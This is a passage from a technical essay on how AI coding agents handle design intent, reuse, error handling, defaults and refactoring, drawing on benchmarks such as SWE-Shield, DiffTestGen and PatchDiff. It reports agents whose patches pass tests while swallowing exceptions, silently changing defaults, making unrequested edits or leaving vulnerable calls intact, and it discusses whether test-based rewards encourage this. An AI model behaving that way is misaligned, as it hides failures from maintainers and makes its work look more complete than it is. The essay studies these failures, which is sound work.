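Giving the agent more information about its earlier code didn't necessarily increase reuse. With one model, a short list of the functions the agent had already written and what they did raised reuse of its own code from 30.0% to 67.8%, while pasting in their full source left it at 29.2%. The list also came with encouragement to reuse the functions, which may account for some of the difference. With the list, the agent explored less, and its reuse of library functions fell from 58.9% to 50.5%.

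These rates depend on the reference solutions, which another language model wrote. An agent scores lower if its solution is good but needs different functions. The measure of duplication, by contrast, can make agents look better than they are. It counts a function as repeated if the new code doesn't call it but calls at least 80% of the functions it calls, and it considers only functions that call at least three others. Our `backoff_delay` calls none, and the measure would miss a similarly small `backoff`. Short helpers are easy to rewrite without noticing, so the true amount of duplication is probably higher.

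Unlike Ma and colleagues, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared agents with human developers in *More Code, Less Reuse*, though only for one project, crewAI. They used a model that turns each function into a list of numbers, so that functions with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each of 617 pull requests, they recorded the highest similarity between a new function and an existing one. The average was 0.2867 for agents and 0.1532 for people.

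This is suggestive, but I don't think it shows that agents duplicate twice as much, because similar code isn't always needless repetition and taking the maximum favours pull requests that add few functions.

A pull request that adds many functions has more chances of a close match. Huang and colleagues also found that reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests were slightly less negative in tone, but they did not check whether the reviewers had seen the repetition.

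### When the existing code is a poor guide

So far, the existing code has been the standard, but sometimes it is bad. Suppose every function in a project hides its errors, and an agent has to add another. A statistical check would flag a function that reports errors properly, because it looks unlike the rest of the project. Similarly, the comparison Zou and colleagues used allows a file that already breaks a criterion to keep breaking it.

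Agents mostly follow the conventions in a project's existing code. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), Zhu, Xu and colleagues had four agents add an endpoint (an address where a web service answers requests) to a small Python project. Each task allowed two working solutions, such as returning an ID as a number or as a string. With no examples in the project, all four agents preferred the same solution in each of six such pairs. When all the existing endpoints used the other solution, they followed the existing code in 359 of 360 trials.

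Copying the existing style is often right even when the style is poor, because a lone exception makes the code harder to follow and a full clean-up goes beyond the task. It is wrong if the maintainers have decided to abandon that style, which the agent can't tell from the code. Writing the decision down works well. When every existing endpoint used the old style, two of the agents produced working code in the desired style in 59 of 60 trials if the task included a written rule that took priority over existing code. They did so in 38 of 60 trials with a code example but no rule, and in none without guidance.

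When a codebase has two styles and Naturalize finds no consensus, it makes no suggestion. This reflects the code accurately but leaves the agent to choose. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the agents chose by location. When the three endpoints for the same kind of data used one style and three endpoints for another kind used the opposite, the agents matched the closer group in 96% of trials. That is sensible, because people who read one of these files will probably read the others. But the agents were also sensitive to details that shouldn't matter. Moving examples to different files in the closer group, without changing the number of examples, could change adoption of a style from 0% to 100%.

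Counting files is not enough to tell which style a change should follow. If 40 files use one style and the five newest use another, the team may be partway through a migration, or it may have tried the new style and given up, and the code can be identical in both cases.

The hardest case is an existing pattern or helper that nearly fits. RepoNorm, He and colleagues' tool for inferring a project's norms before an agent starts work, encountered this in Jinja, whose filters are functions that transform values in a template. The filters `first` and `random` both return a special "undefined" value when their input is empty, so the tool initially inferred that every filter that reduces a list to one value does the same. It then searched for counterexamples and found `sum`, which normally returns zero for empty input, and `join`, which returns an empty string. It therefore narrowed the rule to filters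 that select one element, such as `first`, `last` and `max`.

Suppose an agent has to add a `median` filter. With an odd number of values, the median is one of the elements, and the rule applies. With an even number, it is usually the average of the middle two, and the filter looks more like `sum`. The rule therefore doesn't determine how to handle an empty list, and someone has to decide what Jinja's users would expect. Even a rule that seems clear may be wrong. In a sample of the norms RepoNorm produced, 86% were correct.

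The duplicate function in client.py might be such a case. Suppose the project's `backoff` waits 1, 10 and then 100 seconds because its author wrote it for overnight jobs. Calling it from `fetch` would reuse existing code but keep visitors to a web page waiting almost two minutes. The agent's `backoff_delay` waits 1, 2 and 4 seconds, which is much more suitable. It may be tidiest to give `backoff` an optional maximum delay, but it is in a file the agent isn't allowed to edit. Within client.py, the agent could call `backoff` and cap the result, or keep its own function and explain why in the pull request. A measure of reuse would score the cap higher, but a maintainer who knows that the delays for overnight jobs are about to change might prefer the separate function.

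## Respecting the intent behind a design

A program can read the waits of 1, 10 and 100 seconds from the project's `backoff` function because they are part of the code's structure, like the list of files that import the function. Design intent, the reasoning behind that structure, is harder to read. The author chose these waits for overnight jobs, but the numbers don't show that. An agent that knows the reason can work out that a web page may use shorter waits, instead of guessing.

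A design constraint limits how people may solve a problem in a given project, even if the tests don't check for it. The code's structure alone doesn't reveal these constraints, since some of that structure is just how somebody happened to write it.

### Naur's argument

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the classic statement of the problem, Naur argues that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of the program, which he calls a theory, and that code and documentation are secondary. Naur took the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In this sense, a person has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

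Naur's main example is a compiler that group A had written and group B wanted to extend to a slightly larger language. B received the full code, long written discussions of the design, and A's personal advice. In several major cases, B still proposed additions that ignored what the compiler's structure already offered and would have ruined its simplicity. Members of A spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the structure. Other programmers later took over B's compiler without help from A. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but miscellaneous additions had made it useless.

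Naur argues from this example that to change a program well, a programmer has to see how the new demand resembles what the program already does. He says nobody can state the criteria for this resemblance, just as nobody can for the resemblance between two faces or tunes. Since documents hold only what people can state, he concludes that the theory stays with the people who built the program, and newcomers acquire it by working alongside them. He calls a program dead once that team dissolves, and considers it impossible to recover the theory from the documentation alone.

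The example supports only a weaker conclusion. The documents did discuss the facilities that B overlooked, so B's problem was failing to see that they applied. The claim about criteria is also dated. Trained models recognise faces although nobody has written down how, so the lack of stated criteria prevents us from writing a rule book but not from building a system that learns from examples.

Recent papers on coding agents disagree about where the theory of a program should be kept. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) follows Naur and concludes that the programmer alone must hold the theory, because the model cannot learn it. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues that the theory has to be kept outside minds, mainly in code, because agents remember nothing between sessions. Agents' lack of memory is a good reason to write down more of the theory, but it doesn't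 show that anyone has done so.

A more promising reply to Naur is that reviews and commit history already record much of the theory. A design document contains what the builders thought worth explaining, while a review thread shows what a newcomer got wrong and how someone who knew the design responded, which is the kind of advice that A gave B. The difficulty is getting this knowledge to the agent in time. According to *PRAXIS* (2026), an agent that lacks tacit knowledge doesn't notice the gap and so won't look for what it's missing, and a tool should supply the knowledge when the agent reaches the relevant code.

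### Extracting constraints from reviews

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, apply this reply on a large scale. Their benchmark, SWE-Shield, adds design constraints from the projects' own code reviews to existing sets of issues. Each constraint describes a problem and gives one or more options for solving it. Each option includes what to do and why, when it applies, and example code.

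The extraction method, DesignHunter, first breaks reviews into individual suggestions. It gives a language model six comments at a time, with the previous six as context, to extract the design problems, the suggestions and the reviewers' reasons. The model discards procedural remarks such as "please rebase". DesignHunter then compares the lines under discussion in the first and final versions of the pull request, and uses a model to judge whether the author adopted each suggestion. It keeps rejected suggestions because they may help explain the alternatives.

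The second stage groups suggestions that address the same problem, using a similarity score:

```
similarity = 0.8 × closeness in meaning + 0.2 × closeness in the review history
```

Two suggestions from the same pull request get 0.3 for closeness in history, plus small bonuses if they share a file or a date. Without the bonuses, if their closeness in meaning is 0.7, their overall score is 0.62. This is just above the threshold of 0.6, so they form a candidate group. If they came from different pull requests, the score would be 0.56 and they would not be grouped. A language model then decides whether to merge each candidate group into one constraint or split it.

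This produced 10,885 constraints. Two experienced developers checked a sample of 374 and judged 90.4% of them valid. The researchers linked constraints to issues in two ways. They took constraints from the review of the pull request that resolved each issue, and they searched the project's other reviews for constraints that resemble the design decisions in the accepted patch. People then checked all 2,458 proposed links and kept 1,787, which cover 495 issues in six repositories.

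The first route may be unfair because an agent starting from the issue could not have read the review of the fix, which came later. The agent could sometimes have inferred the constraint from older code or discussions, but in other cases the reviewer may have thought of it only during the review.

Three language models check each patch. Each model is given the issue, the constraint's options and the patch, and assesses whether an option's conditions hold and, if so, whether the patch follows that option. The verdict is "satisfied" or "violated" if at least two models agree on it, and neutral otherwise. Two developers reviewed the verdicts on 318 patches and agreed with 80.8% of them.

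### What SWE-Shield found

The table shows results for seven combinations of agent program and model. "Verified" refers to issues from SWE-bench Verified, and "Pro" to issues from SWE-bench Pro, whose patches are much longer. A patch counts as satisfying its constraints only if at least one constraint applies and the patch follows all those that apply.

| Agent and model | Part | Passes tests | Satisfies constraints | Violates at least one | None applies |
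|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingxi, Kimi K2 | Verified | 70.3% | 32.6% | 43.4% | 24.0% |
| Sonar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 73.8% | 39.2% | 36.7% | 24.2% |
| Live-SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro | Verified | 77.0% | 42.8% | 36.2% | 21.0% |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Pro | 13.4% | 41.5% | 39.9% | 18.6% |
| SWE-agent, Kimi K2 | Pro | 18.2% | 40.7% | 43.1% | 16.2% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5 | Pro | 30.4% | 39.1% | 41.1% | 19.8% |
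| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Pro | 42.7% | 50.2% | 37.2% | 12.7% |

On the Verified part, agents pass the tests on 70% to 77% of issues but satisfy the constraints on only 33% to 43%. The best result is 50.2%, on the Pro part, which Yu and colleagues describe as half of the patches failing to adhere to the constraints. But by their own figures, only about 37% of those patches violated a constraint, and another 13% had no applicable constraint.

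The measure is also strict. If four constraints apply to each patch and an agent follows each with a probability of 80%, independently of the others, it will satisfy all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). An agent could therefore score about 40% while following most constraints. There is no human score for comparison, and Yu and colleagues found that some patches the projects had accepted also break constraints. The models all date from 2025, and today's may do better.

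Still, models that did better on the tests didn't produce much better designs. On the Pro part, the pass rate more than tripled from the weakest model to the strongest, but satisfaction varied by only 11 points.

The researchers also tested whether passing patches were more likely to respect the design. For Live-SWE-agent, 45% of passing patches satisfied their constraints, compared with 36% of failing ones. The association, measured by Cramér's V (0 is no association, 1 is a perfect one), was at most 0.12 for any agent, and none of the seven results was statistically significant.

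This is good evidence that tests are a poor substitute for a design review, but the true association may be somewhat stronger, because errors by the judge would hide part of it. The published values also match the table only if patches with no applicable constraint count as violations, although Yu and colleagues report excluding them.

Finally, the researchers gave agents the relevant constraints and asked them to revise their patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved the most, with its violation rate falling from 37.15% to 30.80%. Every other agent's rate also stayed above 30%, and only GPT-5 passed slightly more tests after revising. One agent recognised that it should reuse the project's existing `min` and `max` functions, but its patch still fell back on its own version in some situations.

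Supplying the missing knowledge helped less than it should have if that were the whole problem. Some of the remaining violations may be the judge's mistakes, and an agent revising a finished patch may tend to keep its approach rather than start again. But Group B had the documents, and in SWE-Gate, agents had the reviewer's constraint from the start and still often failed to meet it.

### distinct() and Exists()

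Yu and colleagues motivate their benchmark with a bug in Django, a Python web framework that supports several databases. Django's `limit_choices_to` option restricts the choices in a form's drop-down list. In *ForeignKey with m2m filter can duplicate foreign model entries in ModelForm/ModelChoiceField*, the user mattimustang described a list limited to items in certain groups. An item in two of those groups appeared twice because the database returned one row for each match.

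Wesseling, in *limit_choices_to on a ForeignKey can render duplicate options in formfield*, later reported the same fault and supplied a patch. The fix itself was one added call, `.distinct()`, which tells the database to drop repeated rows. The solution Django eventually adopted uses `Exists()` instead. In simplified form, the two queries look like this:

```sql
-- distinct()
SELECT DISTINCT item.* FROM item
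JOIN item_groups ON item_groups.item_id = item.id
WHERE item_groups.group_id IN (1, 2);

-- Exists()
SELECT item.* FROM item
WHERE EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM item_groups
  WHERE item_groups.item_id = item.id
    AND item_groups.group_id IN (1, 2));
```

The first query produces duplicates and then compares whole rows to remove them. The second checks whether each item has at least one matching group, so it produces no duplicates.

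A maintainer committed the `distinct()` version in 2011. Soon afterwards, urandom reported in *Distinct queries will cause errors with some custom model fields* that it broke working forms. PostgreSQL, one of the supported databases, can't compare values in a `point` column, so it rejected the whole query. Another developer found that Oracle did the same with long text. With a release close, the maintainer reverted the fix and let the duplicates return. (According to the ticket, `distinct()` caused errors on PostgreSQL, though Yu and colleagues write that it failed to handle the duplication correctly there.) On the developers' mailing list, Rekucki had already suggested a subquery that avoids the comparison, but almost ten years passed before `Exists()` was added.

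Yu and colleagues gave the same issue to Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro. It chose `distinct()` and passed every test in the benchmark.

The problem was partly a missing test. A test with a `point` column on PostgreSQL would have caught the error. A maintainer asked for one on the ticket, and Wesseling answered that the case was hard to test. But other solutions would also have passed that test, including Wesseling's later patch, which removed the duplicates in Python. The maintainer was unhappy with that patch because it looped over all the results. Each new test can exclude one bad solution, but somebody who knows what the project cares about has to choose among the rest.

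### When the intent is disputed or out of date

Django's maintainers disagreed about `distinct()` even before it broke anything. One closed mattimustang's report as invalid, arguing that removing repeated rows couldn't make a difference, until mattimustang supplied an example. Another wanted Django to work out when duplicates could arise and apply `distinct()` only then. Others preferred to replace `limit_choices_to` with something more flexible.

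A format that lists several options with their conditions works well for disagreements that depend on circumstances. For example, it can record that `distinct()` is fine where the database can compare every column. It works less well when two maintainers want different things in the same circumstances. DesignHunter then records which suggestion the author adopted, such as `distinct()` in early 2011, but that shows only whose view prevailed. Where the record shows an unresolved dispute, a checker should report it and let a person decide, since marking either choice as a violation would only repeat one side's opinion.

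Intent also goes out of date, sometimes quickly, as the rest of the Django story shows. In *Deleting objects after searching related many to many field crashes the admin*, Patel reported a crash in Django's admin pages. The admin search used `distinct()`, and a recently added check blocked deleting the results of such a query. The maintainers switched the search to `Exists()`, and a commit message from that work describes `distinct()` as "not preferred". An agent reading the history at that point could reasonably have inferred the rule "use `Exists()` to prevent duplicates".

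Two years later, Lupien reported in *MySQL 8.0 hangs indefinitely when using the admin search* that the new query had brought down a live system. With only 500 members in the database, the query went through 125 million rows. Achtemichuk had made a similar complaint about the form fix when it was new, in *MySQL performance regression in forms.models.apply_limit_choices_to_to_formfield*. A query on an older version of MySQL took 26 seconds to return 21 rows. A maintainer couldn't reproduce the problem on a newer version and closed the ticket, so Achtemichuk put the old code back in his own copy.

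Lupien's issue is also a case where the task required breaking the rule. Simon Charette, a Django developer, traced the problem to the check on deletion and proposed relaxing it so that the admin search could return to `distinct()`. Another developer asked whether this was safe, quoting a maintainer's earlier view that combining `distinct()` with deletion was a bad idea. Charette explained that the check existed because, when a query merges rows that differ in their primary key (the column that identifies each record), it is unclear which of them to delete. Plain `distinct()` on complete records never merges such rows, so the check was stricter than its purpose required. The maintainers relaxed it and reverted the admin search, but left the form fix unchanged.

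Charette could do this because he knew what the check was for. An agent with only the rule "never delete after `distinct()`" would have had to choose between obeying it and fixing the bug. The reason is therefore worth recording next to each constraint, preferably as a fact that somebody can recheck. The instruction "Use `Exists()` in the admin because deletion rejects `distinct()`" becomes doubtful once deletion stops rejecting it, and a program could detect that change. Ghimire and Damian cite an experiment in which an architecture document helped a model's code conform to the intended design, but add that such guidance helps only if it is correct.

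When a request openly conflicts with a constraint, the agent should normally follow the request, because the person asking may well know about the constraint and have decided to drop it. The agent should depart from the design only as far as the task requires and explain this in the pull request. Lupien's issue was harder to handle because Lupien asked only for the search to stop hanging and didn't mention the check on deletion. Charette described three options on the ticket and explained his preference before writing any code. An agent would do well to copy him, since a maintainer can reject a proposal in a sentence but may approve a patch that passes all its tests without noticing that it relaxes a safety check.

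## Changed defaults and error handling inside permitted files

Django's maintainers relaxed their check on deletion with a small edit, but the edit affected any code that deletes the results of such a query. Changes to defaults and error handling can also affect code in other files, and a list of permitted files doesn't prevent this because it only limits where an agent can edit. Suppose 40 functions elsewhere in our example project call `fetch`, and 35 of them don't pass a timeout. Changing `DEFAULT_TIMEOUT` in client.py changes the wait for those 35, and changing what `fetch` does on failure affects all 40, though none of their files appears in the diff.

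A default is the value or behaviour that applies when the caller specifies none. Callers that rely on a default usually contain no sign of it in their code. A search for `timeout=` would find the five callers that the edit doesn't affect and miss the other 35.

An exception stops the current function and passes up through the callers until one handles it. If none does, the program usually stops with an error message. According to *Retrofitting Code Using LLMs to Support Exceptional Behavior* (2026), signalling errors explicitly lets callers handle them and prevents later failures that are hard to diagnose.

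Code swallows an exception when it catches it and continues without handling or reporting it. A silent fallback is a substitute value or method that code uses after a failure without reporting the failure to the caller. The patch to client.py swallows every exception in `fetch` and returns `None`. This is a fairly mild fallback, because a caller that checks for `None` can detect that something failed, though not what. An empty list would be worse, since it could also be a valid result.

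### Hyrum's law

According to Hyrum's law, named after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on every observable behavior it has, documented or not. So whether a change is harmless depends on the callers as well as the code. An agent can check this in a small private project by reading all the callers, but the maintainers of a public library can't, because most of the callers are in other people's projects.

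Taken literally, the law would count against almost any change, including bug fixes, since somebody may rely on the bug. Feathers points out in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility* that users can force a project to stay compatible with behaviour its maintainers would rather drop. The law is therefore a poor reason to forbid changes, but it does justify looking for affected callers and mentioning the change in the pull request. It also weakens "nobody will notice" as a defence of an unrequested edit, particularly as most of the surplus code that Goel and colleagues examined did change behaviour.

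### Two callers of fetch

Here are two functions that call `fetch`. The first shows a price on a web page, and the second sends the day's orders to a warehouse:

```python
def show_price(item):
    try:
        response = fetch(PRICE_URL + item)
    except Exception:
        return "Price unavailable"
    return response.text

def submit_orders(orders):
    for order in orders:
        fetch(SUBMIT_URL + order.id)
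        order.mark_sent()
```

Suppose the server never answers, and `send` raises an exception when the timeout expires. Before the patch, `show_price` waited 10 seconds and then displayed "Price unavailable". After the patch, it waits 30 seconds, by which time many visitors have left. `fetch` then returns `None`, so the `except` branch never runs, and the last line fails because `None` has no text. The visitor gets an error page, and the error log points to `show_price` instead of the server.

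The patch has a worse effect on `submit_orders`. Before the patch, the first failed request raised an exception and stopped the job before it marked any order as sent, so somebody could rerun it later. After the patch, the loop ignores the `None` and marks every order as sent, so the job finishes normally even though the warehouse receives nothing. The function already failed to check for a 503 reply, but it was safe against a dead server until the patch.

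The retry that the user asked for also affects callers. `fetch` can now send four requests, with pauses of 1, 2 and 4 seconds between them. If a struggling server takes almost the full time limit before each 503, the longest waits are roughly:

```
before the patch:               10          =  10 seconds
with the retry only:            4 × 10 + 7  =  47 seconds
with the retry and new timeout: 4 × 30 + 7  = 127 seconds
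```

So even a patch that made only the change requested in the issue would break a web page that needs an answer within 10 seconds. The agent could limit the total time, or at least mention the longer wait in the pull request.

Some mechanical checks would help here. If the project declared that `fetch` always returns a response, a type checker, which compares such declarations with the code, would reject `return None`. A test with a simulated dead server would catch the missing exception, but someone would have to write it. *ADAPT* (2026) cites an analysis of 160 popular GitHub repositories, in which an average of 63% of the merged pull requests that changed production code in 2025 didn't change any test file.

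### Differential testing

Differential testing doesn't need anyone to write down the right answer, because it uses the old code for comparison. It works roughly like this:

1. Set up one copy of the project without the change and one with it.
2. Choose inputs that reach the changed code. For `fetch`, these include the server's behaviour, so the tester needs a simulated server.
3. Run both copies on each input, and record the output or the type of error.
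4. Repeat the runs, and discard any input whose result varies by itself.
5. Report the inputs on which the two copies differ.

Hu, Cadar and Pradel (2026), in *DiffTestGen*, define a difference precisely. The two versions differ on a test if only one of them raises an error, if both do but the types of error differ, or if neither does and the outputs differ. For client.py, this gives:

| Server's behaviour | Old `fetch` | New `fetch` | Difference? |
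|---|---|---|---|
| Answers normally after 1 second | Response | Same response | No |
| Returns 503 once, then answers normally | 503 response | Normal response | Yes |
| Refuses the connection | Exception | `None` | Yes |
| Answers normally after 20 seconds | Exception | Normal response | Yes |
| Returns 503 every time | 503 response | 503 response, 7 seconds later | No |

Only the difference in the second row was requested. The new timeout causes the difference in the fourth row, where a request that used to fail now succeeds. That looks like an improvement unless you know that visitors leave after 10 seconds. The delay in the last row doesn't count as a difference because the definition ignores how long the code takes.

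#### Refactorings

When somebody asks for a refactoring, they have already said that behaviour should stay the same, so a difference on any legitimate input is a fault. Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, used fuzzing, which means generating large numbers of varied inputs automatically. They asked six models to simplify or speed up small Python programs, then ran the old and new versions on 1,000 or 2,000 inputs each. A refactoring counted as equivalent only if the outputs matched every time:

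```
equivalent(C, C′) = 1 if C(i) = C′(i) for every generated input i
                    0 otherwise
```

After excluding refactorings that timed out or didn't compile, 3,538 remained. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of these changed behaviour. Existing tests missed 202 of the 933 faulty ones, or about 22%. Having more tests didn't help much. Tests missed 22% of the faulty refactorings in the set with 21 tests per problem, and 21% in the set with about 8 per problem.

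The models ranged from CodeLlama to GPT-4o and Olmo-3, all well behind current ones, and they answered a single prompt without running any code. Today's agents probably do much better. The gap between the tests and the fuzzer is more likely to remain, because it depends on the tests as well as the models. Even fuzzing is conclusive only when it finds a difference, since two programs can match on 2,000 inputs and differ on the next one.

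#### Ordinary pull requests

Most changes are supposed to alter behaviour. DiffTestGen generates tests for ordinary pull requests to Python projects that change at most three source files. If a change is in an internal function, the tool traces calls backwards to find public functions that reach it. A language model then writes tests and gets back any errors and a list of changed lines that the tests didn't run.

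Hu and colleagues tried this on 463 pull requests to four projects, including pandas and SciPy. With gpt-5-mini, it took about 16 minutes and cost about 4 cents per pull request, which is cheap enough for routine use. But it found differences in behaviour in 78.2% of them, so a check that rejected every such difference would reject most pull requests.

The researchers took 70 pull requests where only their tool had found differences and used Testora's language model to judge whether each difference was intended. It flagged seven. The researchers inspected those and found five real bugs and two false alarms. They didn't inspect the other 63 in the same way, so the number of missed violations is unknown.

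#### Comparing an agent's fix with the developer's

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) compares agents' fixes with developers' fixes for the same issues, rather than with the old code. Its tool, PatchDiff, shows a language model both patches and asks for tests that pass with one and fail with the other. The paper applies PatchDiff to CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands, agent systems that solved 53% to 62% of SWE-bench Verified according to the benchmark's own tests, so the results describe an early generation of agents. The model that wrote PatchDiff's tests, gpt-4o-mini, dates from July 2024.

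Of the patches that had passed the benchmark's tests, 29.6% behaved differently from the developer's. One of them shows how a fix can silence an error. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, rejects points with imaginary coordinates. When a user switched off automatic evaluation, it wrongly rejected ordinary points too, because the function `im(a)`, which should give the imaginary part, always counted as true. Simplified, the two patches look like this, where `reject_if_any` stands for the code that raises the error:

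```python
# CodeStory
if evaluate:
    reject_if_any(im(a) for a in coords)

# The developer
reject_if_any(im(a).is_zero is False for a in coords)
```

Both patches stop the false error. CodeStory's patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, so SymPy would accept points that really are imaginary. PatchDiff found this by creating such a point.

The researchers then examined 77 of the differing patches by hand. They judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and couldn't decide about the other 51, even though they had the issue, the project's code and the developer's fix. In one undecided case, saving a Matplotlib figure to a file had crashed because of an attached object called the canvas. The agent's fix left the canvas empty after reloading, while the developer's kept it available. The user hadn't said in the issue which behaviour they wanted.

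The agent's patch did something extra in 21 of the 77 cases and left out part of the developer's change in 4. Extra changes were responsible for 8 of the 22 incorrect patches. Closer review of such changes is reasonable, but on these figures most of them weren't clearly wrong.

### How often agents swallow exceptions

Linters can easily find broad exception handlers, such as `except Exception`. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) ran linters on code before and after 302,579 commits by five AI coding assistants, including Copilot and Claude. Broad exception handling was the most common problem the commits introduced, with 41,374 cases, or 14.9% of all the issues in Python code. In one case, in the web-archiving program ArchiveBox, Claude Code wrapped the loading of a data file in `except: pass`, which discards any error. The project fixed it within hours.

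Only 9.1% of the commits introduced any issue that the tools could detect, so most didn't add a broad handler. The study also has no comparison with human developers, who write plenty of such handlers too.

*AIRA* (Parris, 2026) uses a scanner for code that hides its failures to compare files attributed to AI agents with files by people, matched by language and size. The scanner found 263 exception-handling problems in 955 AI-attributed files and 185 in 955 files by people. An earlier pilot with 300 files on each side found 61 and 43, also a ratio of about 1.4. For scattered fallbacks, the larger comparison found no real difference (33 and 35).

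This is moderate evidence that agents swallow exceptions more often than people do, and no evidence that they add more fallbacks. Parris built the scanner to look for a pattern Parris already suspected, and didn't match the files by type of software. If agents work more on web services and people more on numerical libraries, that alone could produce a gap, because network code has more failures to catch.

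### Whether training encourages it

In an October post, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2025) described language models as "mortally terrified of exceptions" and suspected that reinforcement learning was the cause. Parris similarly suggests, also without testing the idea, that models learn to avoid crashes because human raters punish a crash more than a quietly wrong result.

For rewards based on tests, it helps to ask when a broad handler would change the reward:

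```
effect on the pass rate = p − q

p = chance that the handler turns a failing run into a passing one
q = chance that it turns a passing run into a failing one
```

The handler rescues a run if the agent's code crashes during a test that doesn't check the result closely. It spoils a run if a test expects the exception. If it rescues 3 runs in 100 and spoils 1, the pass rate rises by 2 percentage points, and training will favour the handler. This is plausible in projects that rarely test their failure paths, because the handler will spoil few runs there. But if no test simulates a failure, as in client.py, the handler has no effect on the reward, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. The habit could then come from the human code that the model learned from.

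Comparing the same model on the same tasks before and after training on test results would show which explanation is right. Evidence from other areas is only suggestive. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) argues that rewarding only success can encourage models to guess, and reports fewer errors in Minesweeper after training that ranked an explicit fallback below success but above error. In that setting the model handles its own failures, which differs from writing code that will handle someone else's.

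Agent developers seem to regard the habit as a problem. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends a prompt that forbids broad error handlers and "success-shaped fallbacks" and tells the model to pass errors on or report them.

A blanket ban would go too far, though. If a profile picture fails to load, the page should show a blank one. A program that runs hundreds of separate jobs should record a failed job and start the next. *OmniCode* (2026) has a more balanced criterion: turn expected failures into suitable fallbacks at the right layer, and avoid swallowing unexpected ones. A linter can find the handler, but deciding which failures were expected takes knowledge of the project. Any error policy the project has is a design constraint like the others.

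### When the old default was the bug

Liu and colleagues describe a search tool in which the agent Devin called a web service without setting a timeout. The library waits indefinitely by default, so the program can hang if the service stops responding. The researchers found the call still in the project's latest version.

Suppose somebody fixes it with a 30-second limit. On a search that takes 40 seconds, the old version returns results and the new one raises an exception. A differential test reports this the same way it would a regression, and a user with slow searches may well complain. The fix is still right for most people, and the others can set a longer limit if the tool lets them.

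If the issue asks for a new default, the agent should change it, add a test, and note the change in the pull request. OpenAI's prompt similarly tells the model to flag intentional changes in behaviour and add tests for them. If the agent notices a bad default while working on something else, it should usually report it and leave it alone. An agent that thought 10 seconds was too short in client.py could have said so in one sentence and let the maintainers decide, instead of leaving them to discover the change.

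### When a fix has to fail loudly

Error handling matters most where a failure should stop the program. Suppose a login page uses `fetch` to download a list of blocked accounts:

```python
blocked = fetch(BLOCKED_URL)
if user in blocked.text.split():
    deny(user)
```

Before the patch, an exception was raised when the server was down and nobody could log in, which security engineers call failing closed. After the patch, `blocked` is `None` and the second line crashes, so the page still fails closed, but only by accident. Then somebody sees the crash in the log and changes the condition to `if blocked and user in blocked.text.split()`. The change looks like a routine repair, but it makes the page fail open, so blocked users can log in while the server is down.

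A security fix may also need to add an exception. Suppose an agent makes `send` check each reply's digital signature and raise an exception if the reply is forged. This change in behavior is intended, because the old version accepted forged replies. A rule against new exceptions would block the fix. The `except Exception` in `fetch` would partly undo it, because a forged reply would look the same as a server that is down, and nobody would have a reason to investigate.

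The most useful input for a differential test of a security fix is the attack itself. If the old and new versions respond to it in the same way, the fix hasn't worked, even if every other test passes. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 170 silent failures in agents' work and found that agents often renamed variables or added length checks while leaving the vulnerable call intact.

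## How much refactoring a task justifies

An agent that renames the variables around a vulnerable call has refactored the code instead of fixing it. More often, an agent completes the task and also refactors, like the one that added a retry to client.py and renamed four functions. The usual definition of refactoring comes from the programmer Martin Fowler, whose 1999 wording appears in O'Reilly's *Introduction to Refactoring*. By this definition, refactoring makes the internal structure of software easier to understand and modify without changing its observable behaviour. Tests can check some of the behaviour, but many edits that preserve it don't make the code any easier to understand or modify.

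Refactoring is proportionate to a task if the benefit to that task or likely later ones justifies the extra reviewing and the risk of breaking something. By that standard, renaming even four functions can be too much, though restructuring a file can be fine.

### Required, preparatory and incidental refactoring

Refactoring is required if the agent can't complete the task without it. For example, if the task is to rename `fetch` to `get`, every line that calls it has to change. Refactoring is preparatory if it makes the task easier, and incidental if it merely happens alongside the task.

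Suppose client.py had no `send` function, and `fetch`, `upload` and `delete` each contained the same 12 lines for sending a request. Someone files an issue asking for a retry in all three. The agent could paste an 8-line retry into each function, which adds 24 lines. Or it could do preparatory refactoring, moving the repeated lines into one new function, and then add the retry there. This removes 36 lines and adds 24 (13 for the new function, 3 for the calls to it and 8 for the retry). The diff has 60 changed lines instead of 24, but the file is 12 lines shorter than before, and the next change to the retry needs one edit instead of three. Renaming `mk_headers` in the same patch would be incidental refactoring.

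The task doesn't strictly require the new function, because pasting works. Copying code nearly always works, so by that standard tasks seldom require refactoring unless the request asks for it. But in a project whose maintainers reject duplicated code, merging the three copies is part of the job. Undoing the edit and rerunning the tests doesn't show whether the new function was necessary, because the tests fail without it once the retry is inside the function.

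### Cleaning up as you go

In *Opportunistic Refactoring* (2011), Fowler argues that anyone who sees unclear code should fix it immediately, or at least within a few minutes. Programmers call this the camp site rule, meaning that you leave the code better than you found it. Fowler's main reason is that people who postpone a clean-up often never get to it, so the code gradually degrades and the team has to ask for time to repair it. Small repairs made during other work also tend to be made where they are most useful, because people keep returning to the same parts of the code. Fowler would even fix a problem in a distant part of the codebase straight away.

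But Fowler wants programmers to refactor only while the tests pass, and to stop before one repair leads to a string of others. The Code Whisperer's *Refactoring Just Enough* is stricter. It advises programmers to refactor only code they are about to touch, only as much as the current change needs, and to leave a comment about anything else they notice. It cites the programmer Kent Beck's advice to "make the change easy, then make the easy change". Beck's advice fits the merged sending function well, but it doesn't support renaming functions that the retry doesn't involve.

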